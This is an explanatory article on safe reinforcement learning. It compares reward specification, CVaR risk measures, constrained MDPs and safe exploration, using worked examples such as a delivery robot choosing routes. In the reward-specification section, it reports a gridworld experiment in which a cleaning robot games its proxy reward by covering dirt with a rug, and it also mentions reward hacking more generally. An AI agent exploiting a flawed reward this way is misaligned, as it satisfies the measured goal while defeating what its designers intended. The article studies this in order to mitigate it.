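# Combining objective specification, risk-averse objectives, constrained MDPs and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

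## The four approaches and what each one changes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, such as a robot's control software, to collect as much reward as it can through trial and error. Safe RL deals with the harm the agent may cause during training or in use, and it has four main approaches. Objective specification works on the reward so that it expresses what the designer wants. Risk-averse objectives score an agent on its bad outcomes as well as its average one. Constrained Markov decision processes (MDPs) set a limit on some measured harm and rule out any behaviour that exceeds it. Safe exploration restricts what the agent may try during training. Each approach changes a different part of the same mathematical problem, so the four are easy to combine in theory, but one can also fail while the other three work as intended.

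### The problem they share

The problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$ and on nothing earlier. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Many papers also multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. Because chance enters through the environment and sometimes through the policy, the same policy produces different returns in different episodes. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest average:

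$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Objective specification changes the reward function $r$. Risk-averse criteria replace the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ with a score that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Constrained MDPs restrict the maximization to policies that satisfy the constraints. Safe exploration restricts the episodes the agent may learn from, without changing the formula.

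For example, a delivery robot might have three routes to its customer. Its reward depends on how quickly the parcel arrives. A separate signal, the *cost*, counts unwanted events such as collisions. The operator allows a cost of 25 per episode, called the *budget*.

| Route | Reward | Cost in an episode | Mean cost | Average cost over the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 in 90% of episodes, 100 in the rest | 10 | 100 |
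| B | 8 | 15 every time | 15 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected return takes route A, since cost appears nowhere in the formula above.

The practice of sorting safety methods by what they change goes back to *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by García and Fernández, which divides them into two branches. The first changes the optimisation criterion, for example to the worst case, to a mixture of return and risk, or to return under a constraint. The second keeps the criterion and changes exploration, either with outside knowledge such as a teacher's demonstrations or with a risk measure that guides the agent's choices. García and Fernández noted that constrained problems might belong in the second branch, because the agent still maximises expected return, but placed them in the first because they judged that adding constraints transforms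 the criterion enough.

Their 2015 scheme has no branch for specifying the reward correctly. It treats the reward function as a given part of the MDP, like the states and actions. Later surveys have mostly kept reward specification separate too. For example, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as complementary to safe RL. The four-way division used here is the 2015 scheme with constraints and risk measures separated and reward specification added.

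### Choosing the reward

The reward that a designer writes down, or trains a model to predict, is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the intended one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example in which the two differ. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. Its proxy reward is the number of cells that a cheap sensor registers as free of dirt. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug, which clears the sensor reading just as well in far fewer steps. After 500 training episodes on the proxy, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and had delivered nothing to the bin.

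Risk aversion would not have helped here, because covering dirt reliably earns reward. A constraint on some other harm, such as bumping into walls, would not have helped either. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out more generally that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that fails to capture the true objective. Objective specification means finding a better $r$, either by hand or from human demonstrations and judgements.

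*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a correctly specified reward can still lead to the wrong behaviour, because current deep RL algorithms are not guaranteed to find the optimal policy. In practice, the designer has to look for a reward that makes the particular algorithm behave satisfactorily, which is a messier problem than specifying what the designer wants.

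### Scoring the bad outcomes

A risk-averse criterion looks at the whole distribution of outcomes. The score that matters most for combining the approaches is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. RL borrowed it from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used it to choose investment portfolios. When the outcome is a return, the worst values are the lowest, and *Return Capping* (2025) accordingly reads CVaR as the expected return of the worst-performing share $\alpha$ of trajectories. When the outcome is a cost $C$, the worst values are the highest, and the definition, in the form that *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses, is

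$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{w}\Big\{ w + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-w)^+\big]\Big\}, \qquad (x)^+ = \max(x,0).$$

This looks like a roundabout way to write "average the worst $\alpha$", but it also works when outcomes come in lumps. Consider the worst 20% of trips on route A. Half of those trips are the accidents, at cost 100, and the other half cost nothing, so the average ought to be 50. In the formula the minimum sits at $w=0$ and gives $10/0.2 = 50$. A common shortcut, which averages only the outcomes strictly above the 80th percentile, gives 100, because it throws away the harmless half. At $\alpha = 10\%$ the worst tenth consists entirely of accidents, hence the 100 in the table. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives back the ordinary mean, and smaller values are more cautious. (Some papers write $\alpha$ for the confidence level instead, so that their 0.95 corresponds to 5% here.)

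The *value at risk*, an older measure related to CVaR, is the threshold where the bad tail begins. It doesn't measure how bad outcomes get past that threshold, which is a serious defect when the concern is a rare catastrophe. At the other extreme, a designer can optimise for the single worst outcome. García and Fernández judged that too restrictive in general, because severe events that may never occur then determine the policy.

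If the delivery robot maximizes the CVaR of its return, it still takes route A, however risk-averse it is, because route A earns 10 in every episode and so has a CVaR of 10 for any $\alpha$. The danger shows up in the cost signal, which the return doesn't include. A designer could subtract cost from reward before applying CVaR, but would then have to decide how much reward one unit of cost is worth.

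So far the reward and cost functions have been known, and the uncertainty has been about what happens on the road, which is *risk over outcomes*. *Risk over reward hypotheses* comes from not knowing which reward function is the intended one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road and a vacuuming robot that meets a floor pattern it has never seen. Neither machine has learned how much its owner would mind if it drove on. The car should assume the worst and slow down or change lanes, but the vacuuming robot can guess because a wrong guess would do little harm.

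The same CVaR formula applies to both kinds of risk, but the random quantity is different. For risk over reward hypotheses, the agent holds a probability distribution over candidate reward functions $R$, computes the expected return $v(\pi,R)$ under each one, and takes the CVaR of those expected returns. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, observe that earlier risk-averse and robust methods had mostly dealt with uncertain dynamics and assumed a known reward. Because $v(\pi,R)$ is already an average over episodes, a policy can have a high expected return under every plausible reward function and still do terribly in one episode out of ten. The term "CVaR policy" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states whether the CVaR is taken over episode returns or over reward hypotheses.

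### Limiting which policies count

A *constrained MDP* (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$ to the MDP:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Policies that meet the limit are *feasible*, and the agent picks the best of them. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compare the reward to a list of "do"s and the constraints to a list of "don't"s. Keeping the two separate is useful partly because the constraints can still apply when the task changes. For example, a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. Another reason to separate them is that any single reward is limited in what it can express.

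The standard way to solve a CMDP turns the limit into a price. With a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so maximising over policies amounts to ordinary RL with the reward $r - \lambda c$. An algorithm then alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and updating $\lambda$ by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. This update raises $\lambda$ when the policy's cost $J_c(\pi)$ exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers it, to no less than zero, when the cost is below the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that under suitable conditions, which hold for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, the minimum of $\max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ over $\lambda \ge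 0$ equals the best return in the constrained problem.

The best policy may have to be random. Suppose the robot's budget were 5. Route C would be the only single route within budget, with a reward of 4. But a robot that tosses a fair coin between A and C has a mean cost of exactly 5 and a mean reward of 7. The matching Lagrange multiplier is $\lambda = 0.6$, at which A and C both score 4 after subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. The agent is then indifferent between them, so how often it should take each has to be determined from the budget.

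With the actual budget of 25, all three routes are feasible, because their mean costs are 10, 15 and 0. The robot takes A, which has the highest reward, and the multiplier $\lambda$ falls to zero. Judged by mean cost, A is even safer than B. Someone who dislikes the one-in-ten accident might try raising $\lambda$ by hand, but no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot choose B. A is worth $10 - 10\lambda$ and B is worth $8 - 15\lambda$, so A beats B at every $\lambda \geq 0$, and above 0.6 the robot switches to C.

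Route B is the best choice if the limit instead requires the CVaR of cost at 10% to stay within 25. Route A fails with a CVaR of 100, while B passes with 15 and has a higher reward than C. In this field's terminology, B is *tail-safe* and A is not. The result depends on $\alpha$. The CVaR of A is $10/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ of at least 10%, so A becomes acceptable again once the tail covers 40% of episodes or more. A robot that can randomise could also do slightly better than B alone by taking route A on about 12% of its trips, for a mean reward of 8.24. Tail limits require more complex optimisation methods than mean limits because CVaR is not a sum of per-step expectations.

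*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint. Some are stricter, such as a cap on total cost that must hold with probability 1, or a cap that must hold at every step. Under the first, the agent would also take route B, and even an occasional trip down A would be forbidden.

All of this assumes that the cost function covers the right harms. Osei could write one for a cleaning robot because Osei had designed the loophole it exploited. In a second experiment, Osei added a penalty for every rug the robot laid and for any dirt it still held at the end, with $\lambda$ fixed at 2. The robot stopped laying rugs and delivered two of the four units of dirt, while its proxy score stayed at 23. It also picked up a third unit and never delivered it, so a little of the old exploit survived. The penalty does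 not account for all of the improvement, because demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, those demonstrations dropped out of the robot's memory, and its true performance slid back towards that of the first robot.

Ray and colleagues address the general form of this worry, which is that constrained RL only moves the problem of stating human intentions from the reward to the cost. They answer that any technique for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That is true, but it doesn't resolve the main objection, because a learned cost function can be wrong in the same ways as a learned reward.

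### Restricting the training data

The approaches so far concern the final policy. A robot that settles on route B may first have driven route A two hundred times and had about twenty accidents, while another may have learned the same policy without ever trying A. If an agent exceeds its cost budget while learning, the excess is a *training-time violation*. *Safe exploration* is the attempt to collect training data without unacceptable harm.

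García and Fernández found that most methods that change the criterion aim for a safe policy at the end and do not try to explore safely. Their example is a helicopter controller that may crash constantly if it sometimes picks random actions to learn. They also argue that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid every bad state without some outside knowledge, because random exploration has to visit a state before labeling it as bad. The delivery robot, for example, must have at least one accident, at four times its budget, to learn from experience alone that route A is dangerous. Even after twenty drives on that route, there is a 12% chance that it has had no accident, in which case A looks better than B in every respect.

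This ignorance differs from the randomness that CVaR measures. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), a review of 72 papers, separates *domain risk*, which comes from randomness in the environment, from *exploration risk*, which comes from the agent's limited knowledge of it. A hole in the floor of an otherwise predictable building is only an exploration risk, and the risk disappears once the agent knows where the hole is. Route A's accidents involve both kinds of risk. The agent can learn to expect them, but one trip in ten still goes wrong.

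Ray and colleagues recommend that reports on any constrained algorithm include the final policy's return, whether that policy meets its constraints, and the average cost over the whole of training. This average has to count all of the agent's experience, including exploratory episodes. An algorithm can do well on the first two measures with almost any average cost during training.

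## When a safety requirement can be written as a reward

Constraints and risk measures make an RL problem harder to solve, so a designer might hope to avoid them by writing a reward that penalizes every collision by the right amount and then using ordinary RL. The delivery robot gives some reason to doubt that this will work. Subtracting a fixed multiple of cost from the reward never makes the robot choose route B, whatever the multiple, and with a budget of 5 the correct multiple of 0.6 only makes it indifferent between A and C. A different form of reward might do better.

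This section considers *scalar Markovian* rewards, meaning that at each step the agent receives a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Most RL algorithms assume a reward of this kind, including most that learn the reward from people.

### What it means to express a task

Whether a safety requirement can be written as a reward depends on what the reward has to get right. On a weak definition, a task is a desired policy, and a reward expresses the task if that policy is optimal under it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this makes the question almost trivial, because any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state has a suitable reward. For example, the reward can be 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. A designer who wants the delivery robot to take route B can reward it for doing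 so, but this only works if the designer already knows that route B is the right choice.

Skalse and Abate mostly use a stronger definition, in which a task is an ordering of all policies from worst to best. A reward expresses the task only if expected return ranks the policies in the same order. They use this definition because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce instead.

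Skalse and Abate describe a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura that uses an intermediate definition, in which a task is a set of good policies and a set of bad ones. A CMDP expresses the task if the good policies are feasible and the bad ones are not, and a reward expresses it if the good policies are optimal and the bad ones are not. Under this definition, CMDPs can express strictly more tasks than Markovian rewards.

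### Why a budget is not a weighted sum

Suppose there are several reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_k$, with cost entering as a negative reward, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $R_i$. A designer ranks policies by some rule that uses only these $k$ numbers. Skalse and Abate prove that if any scalar Markovian reward reproduces the ranking, then a weighted sum does:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a).$$

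The proof uses the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which lists how often, on average and with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state. Expected return under any Markovian reward is linear in this list, since it is just visits times reward per visit, added up. Now suppose a reward $R$ reproduces the designer's ranking. Two policies with the same $J_1,\dots,J_k$ rank equally, so they must have the same return under $R$. A linear function that stays the same whenever $J_1,\dots,J_k$ stay the same has to be a linear combination of them. (The full proof also needs the fact that the occupancy measures of all policies vary in enough directions for this step to go through.)

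The theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's version doesn't follow directly from his, because he assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every probability distribution over them. An MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the distributions over them.

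Skalse and Abate formalise the constrained objective by ranking policies that miss a threshold on a second reward by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it by the main reward. No scalar Markovian reward, including a weighted sum of the two, reproduces this ranking unless every policy meets the threshold, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards rank all policies identically. The delivery robot with a budget of 25 is an exception because the constraint has no effect.

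With a budget of 5, the constraint does have an effect, and no reward can replace it. The robot's best policy is to toss a fair coin between A and C. Because expected reward is an average, the coin toss scores exactly halfway between A and C under any reward, so it can't score higher than both. At best, a reward can make A, C and every mixture of them tie, as the penalty of 0.6 did. Even the weak definition therefore fails here if it requires the desired policy to be the only optimal one.

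### The right price without the right policy

Even the correct Lagrange multiplier may not contain enough information to recover the policy. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the assumption that it does the "scalarization fallacy" and gives an example with two states, L and R. In L the agent can stay or move right, and in R it can only stay. The main reward is 1 for moving right or staying in R, and 0 for staying in L. A second reward is the same except that moving right earns $-1$, and the constraint requires the expected value of this second reward to be at least 0. The discount factor is 0, so only the first action counts.

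Let $\beta$ be the probability that the agent starts in L and $p$ the probability that it stays there. The expected values of the two rewards are

$$V_0 = \beta(1-p) + (1-\beta), \qquad V_1 = -\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta).$$

The constraint $V_1 \ge 0$ requires $p \ge (2\beta-1)/\beta$. Since $V_0$ falls as $p$ rises, the best choice when $\beta > 1/2$ is $p^* = (2\beta-1)/\beta$. An agent that starts in L 80% of the time should stay there with probability 0.75. If it starts there two thirds of the time, the probability is 0.5, and if it always starts there, it should never move. The agent's best behaviour in L therefore depends on how often it starts elsewhere. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, because some deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution.

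With multiplier $\lambda$ on the second reward, moving right from L earns $1-\lambda$ and staying earns 0. The agent always moves if $\lambda<1$, which breaks the constraint, and never moves if $\lambda>1$, which gives up reward the constraint allows. The optimal multiplier is 1 for every $\beta$ between one half and 1, although $p^*$ ranges from 0 to 1 over that interval. At $\lambda=1$ the agent is indifferent between all values of $p$. The multiplier therefore gives the correct best return, which is 0.4 when $\beta$ is 0.8, but doesn't determine which $p$ achieves it.

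The same thing happens whenever every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the CMDP. Any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so an RL algorithm that maximises reward with the optimal multiplier may well return a deterministic policy. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks uniformly at random, every strategy breaks even, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent with nothing to exploit. Likewise, a CMDP solution has to be a policy that no change in the multiplier can exploit.

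In a finite CMDP with $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states, so with one constraint the agent needs to randomise in at most one state.

Szepesvári also argues that gradient methods can find the right policy if the multiplier adapts much faster than the policy. The post includes a simulation with one state and two actions, where the agent had to take an unwanted action at least half the time. The probability of that action settled at one half when the policy's step sizes shrank faster than the multiplier's, but kept swinging between 0 and 1 when the step sizes were reversed. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the CMDP learning papers that use two speeds had made the policy adapt faster. The post has no full convergence proof for making the multiplier faster, and even in this small problem that method oscillated and converged slowly.

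### Prices that change while the agent acts

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) abandons the search for a single policy. In its example, a robot monitors two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, with a third state, $R_0$, between them. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either region it can stay or return to $R_0$. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$. The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which puts the robot in each state a third of the time.

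Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time in $R_0$, the maximum possible, which leaves too little time for $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the larger weight is above 1, the robot stays forever in the region with that weight. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so maximizing it doesn't help find the right one.

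A robot with a memory could also solve the problem by repeating the patrol $R_0, R_1, R_1, R_0, R_2, R_2$. It would need no randomness, but it couldn't choose its next move from its current location alone. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues supply the missing memory by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent sees many combinations of state and multipliers and learns to maximise the weighted reward for each. During execution, it acts for $T_0$ steps with the multipliers fixed and then updates each of them:

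$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_i - \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t}\big(r_i(s_t,a_t)-c_i\big)\Big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for requirement $i$, $c_i$ is the required average, $\eta$ is a step size, and the sum runs over the last $T_0$ steps. The multiplier is in effect a running total of the agent's shortfall on that requirement. When the robot has been away from $R_1$ for long enough, $\lambda_1$ passes 1, and the robot goes to $R_1$ and stays until $\lambda_1$ comes down.

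Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and that its expected average reward is at least $P^* - \eta B^2/2$, where $P^*$ is the best achievable value. The theorem assumes that

- some policy satisfies all the requirements with room to spare;
- the difference between reward and requirement never exceeds a bound $B$ in size;
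- the average over each block of $T_0$ steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

The unbiasedness assumption is the most doubtful in practice, because an estimate from a short block depends on where the agent started. An alternative version of the theorem replaces this assumption with a suitable choice of $T_0$. The theorem also assumes that training has found the policy that maximises the weighted reward for each setting of the multipliers, which a neural network will do only approximately.

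The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy at any particular moment is good. In the monitoring example, the learned policy switches between always leaving $R_1$ and always staying, and neither meets the requirements alone, so it would be a mistake to stop the process and keep the latest policy. The same applies to the standard *primal-dual* method, which adjusts the policy and multipliers together during training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran it on the same problem for 400,000 blocks of ten steps and saw the same switching, but with a lag. In one cycle, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 blocks, but the policy didn't respond until about 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. The longer delay caused larger temporary violations.

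They also tested their own method in a continuous ten-by-ten area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, respectively. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5 and updates the multiplier after every trip. An accident exceeds the budget by 95 and each cost-free trip falls 5 below it, so it takes 19 cost-free trips to return the multiplier to its value before the accident. Over many trips, the robot would take A and C about half the time each. Every trip on A would still have a one-in-ten chance of an accident, because the guarantee covers only the long-run average.

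Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, extend the idea of a changing reward beyond budgets. They consider any objective that minimises a convex function $f$ of the occupancy measure $d_\pi$. Constrained MDPs are a special case, and so are imitating an expert's pattern of visits and exploring all states evenly. They show that a fixed reward can't express every such objective, again because a fixed reward always has a deterministic optimum. However, they can rewrite the problem as a game:

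$$\min_{\pi} f(d_\pi) = \min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda}\big[\lambda\cdot d_\pi - f^*(\lambda)\big], \qquad f^*(\lambda) = \sup_{y}\big[\lambda\cdot y - f(y)\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is a vector with one entry for each state and action. In each round, one algorithm chooses $\lambda$ based on the policies so far, and an ordinary RL algorithm then trains on the reward $-\lambda$. If the goal is even exploration, states the agent has rarely visited get a higher reward in the next round. With suitable choices of both algorithms, the average of the occupancy measures after $K$ rounds is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum. So reward is "enough" in the sense that a standard RL algorithm can solve the problem, provided the reward keeps changing.

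Again the solution is the average over all rounds. An average occupancy measure is easy to turn back into a policy in a small problem, but this is much harder with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider storing the entire sequence of networks impractical. The method also handles only objectives that depend on average visit counts. These counts are the same whether one episode in ten has ten collisions or every episode has one, so they can't in general determine the CVaR of an episode's total cost.

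### Risk aversion needs memory

Risk aversion also can't be written as a reward, but for a different reason. If one policy always earns 5 and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, ordinary RL prefers the gamble, which averages 5.5. Economists usually model a preference for the sure 5 by maximising the expectation of a concave function of the outcome, such as the square root. The sure 5 then scores about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66.

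To do this in RL, a designer would need a new reward whose return equals the concave function of the old return. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is just a rescaled and shifted copy of the other:

$$G_1(\xi) = b\,G_2(\xi) + a \quad \text{for every trajectory } \xi, \text{ with } b > 0.$$

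This rules out the standard risk-averse utilities (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic). The paper leaves open whether the restriction on the discount factor is necessary, but the restriction hardly matters in practice because the factor is typically 0.9 or more.

The square root shows why. An agent that goes from 0 to 5 should gain 2.24, while one that goes from 6 to 11 should gain only 0.87. The same five units must be worth different amounts depending on how much the agent has already collected, but a reward based only on the current state and action can't depend on that total.

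The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including many that a given environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state and reward stops at the end, a reward can express any transformation of the return. This applies to the delivery robot if it gets its reward at the end of each trip. Suppose the operator subtracts $C^2/100$ from the reward, where $C$ is the trip's total cost. Route A then scores $10 - 10 = 0$, route B scores $8 - 2.25 = 5.75$, and route C still scores 4. The robot takes route B, which it would not do under any penalty proportional to cost.

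Suppose instead that the cost of 100 builds up from a hundred bumps of 1. Squaring each bump separately gives a total penalty of 1, when it should be 100. The operator can fix this by adding the running cost to the robot's state, so that each new bump adds a larger penalty than the last. This is called *state augmentation*. Methods for limiting the worst episodes similarly add the remaining budget to the state. Skalse and Abate object that exploiting a tree-shaped environment requires detailed knowledge of it, and that the resulting reward would produce different behaviour in other environments. This objection is weaker against a running total, because the agent can keep one in any environment.

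A type of safety requirement that Skalse and Abate call *modal* is harder to write as a reward. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning. They show that an ordinary reward can express such a requirement in any one known environment, but no single reward does so in every environment. A designer would have to work out by hand which states allow a return, which defeats much of the purpose of having the agent learn.

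### What a goal must satisfy

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) represent a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a Markovian reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. They also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

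Four of the axioms come from the expected utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- **Completeness.** For any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence.** If $X$ is better than $Y$, then a coin toss between $X$ and $Z$ is better than the same coin toss between $Y$ and $Z$.
- **Continuity.** If $X$ is better than $Y$ and $Y$ is better than $Z$, some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$.

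These four axioms already guarantee a reward. The designer can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far, but that reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. Roughly, it requires that adding the same step to the front of two futures can only shrink the preference between them, by that step's discount factor. The utility of a step $t$ followed by history $h$ is then $u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$.

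A risk-averse goal can violate the fifth axiom. In Bowling and colleagues' example, chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and then the agent chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. If the agent is averse enough to variance, it should choose the number it did not get, so that the total is always 1. The right choice depends on the past reward, and Bowling and colleagues note that adding this reward to the state solves the problem.

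A budget violates independence, and adding memory to the reward doesn't fix this. In the delivery robot example, with a budget of 5, route C is better than route A because A is over budget. Independence requires this order to stay the same when each route is mixed half and half with C. Mixing C with itself gives C, with a reward of 4. But a coin toss between A and C has a mean cost of 5, which is within budget, and a reward of 7, so the preference reverses. Continuity fails too. The coin toss is better than C, and C is better than A, so some mixture of the coin toss and A should be exactly as good as C. But the coin toss already uses the whole budget, so adding any amount of A makes it infeasible. Bowling and colleagues construct the same two violations in a small environment with two actions.

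This can count against the reward hypothesis or against budgets on average cost. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone who starts with a constrained problem. Someone who finds independence compelling could reply that the budget is the strange part, since it permits a dangerous trip because a coin might have come up the other way. I think the answer depends on who bears the cost. For a company that runs thousands of deliveries and can tolerate a certain number of accidents a year, the budget is sensible and the coin toss is a good way to use it. But a pedestrian who meets the robot on route A is in no less danger because it might have gone another way.

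### Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

Sometimes a penalty is all the designer needs. If the agent must never fail, *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that some finite penalty on failure always suffices. The resulting agent avoids failure whenever it can and is still optimal for the constrained task. The designer doesn't have to find an exact value. If the delivery robot may incur no cost at all, any penalty above 0.6 is enough.

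In principle, a very large penalty would be enough to enforce the safety requirement, but *CSPO* (2026) points out that in deep RL, large coefficients make gradient estimates noisier and can lead to overly cautious policies.

*CSPO* makes this point about a slightly different penalty, which applies only to the excess over the budget. The objective becomes $J(\pi) - \rho\,\phi(J_c(\pi)-d)$, where $\phi$ is zero when the policy is within budget. Suppose the robot takes A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, with a budget of 5. Its mean reward is $4+6p$ and its mean cost is $10p$, so the best choice within budget is $p=0.5$. If $\phi$ is the excess itself, any $\rho$ above 0.6 makes $p=0.5$ the unique optimum. If $\phi$ is the square of the excess, the optimal policy exceeds the budget by $0.3/\rho$ (when $\rho$ is at least 0.06), and this error disappears only as $\rho$ goes to infinity. These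 results are consistent with the impossibility results because the penalty depends on the policy's average cost, and a reward for a single step cannot.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that penalizing cost with a fixed coefficient is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their evidence comes from deep learning in general, not RL. To train a network with at least half its parameters at zero, they needed seven full training runs to find a suitable coefficient, while a constrained method can train such a network in one run. In a classification task with a target of 70% for the average predicted probability of one class, none of the coefficients they tried hit the target, but a Lagrangian method hit it across a wide range of step sizes.

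Part of the difficulty is that a coefficient has no meaning outside its own problem. A budget of 25 means the same in a new city, but the coefficient that keeps the robot within it may be completely different. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, make a related point about objectives such as money, time and carbon emissions, which have no common unit. They prefer to let the user rank the objectives and set a threshold for each, although standard Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge in that setting.

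Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stating a limit explicitly makes a team more accountable. If the team relaxes a budget from 25 to 40, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Lowering a penalty coefficient may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning. Outsiders can also check the finished system against a stated limit.

They suggest that a penalty may be more appropriate than a constraint when a quantity is one preference among several and the designer is willing to trade it off. For example, if each collision costs a known amount in repairs and nothing else, the operator should subtract the repair bill from the reward. Constrained problems can also be hard to solve, and a policy that meets its limit in training may exceed it on new data. In their own non-convex example, the Lagrangian method needed a modified update with enough damping to find the solution.

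Another drawback is that a policy that chooses actions at random is, as Szepesvári notes, hard to justify in many applications, because people will ask why the system treated one case differently from another. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

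The limit must also be on the right quantity, because a limit of 25 on mean cost still allows route A and its accidents.

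## Limiting the worst episodes with a risk measure inside a constraint

A tail limit applies the budget to the average cost of the worst episodes, where a mean limit applies it to the average over all of them. The constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d, \qquad C = \sum_t c(s_t,a_t).$$

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) introduced some of the first RL algorithms for such problems.

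Tightening the mean budget can also limit the delivery robot's worst episodes while keeping the simpler methods, but it sacrifices a lot of reward. No multiplier on mean cost makes the robot choose route B, so it mixes A and C as the mean budget falls, and it meets the tail limit of 25 only when that budget reaches 2.5. It then takes A on a quarter of its trips and C on the rest, for a mean reward of 5.5. Constraining the tail directly at 25 lets it take B on most trips and earn a mean reward of about 8.24.

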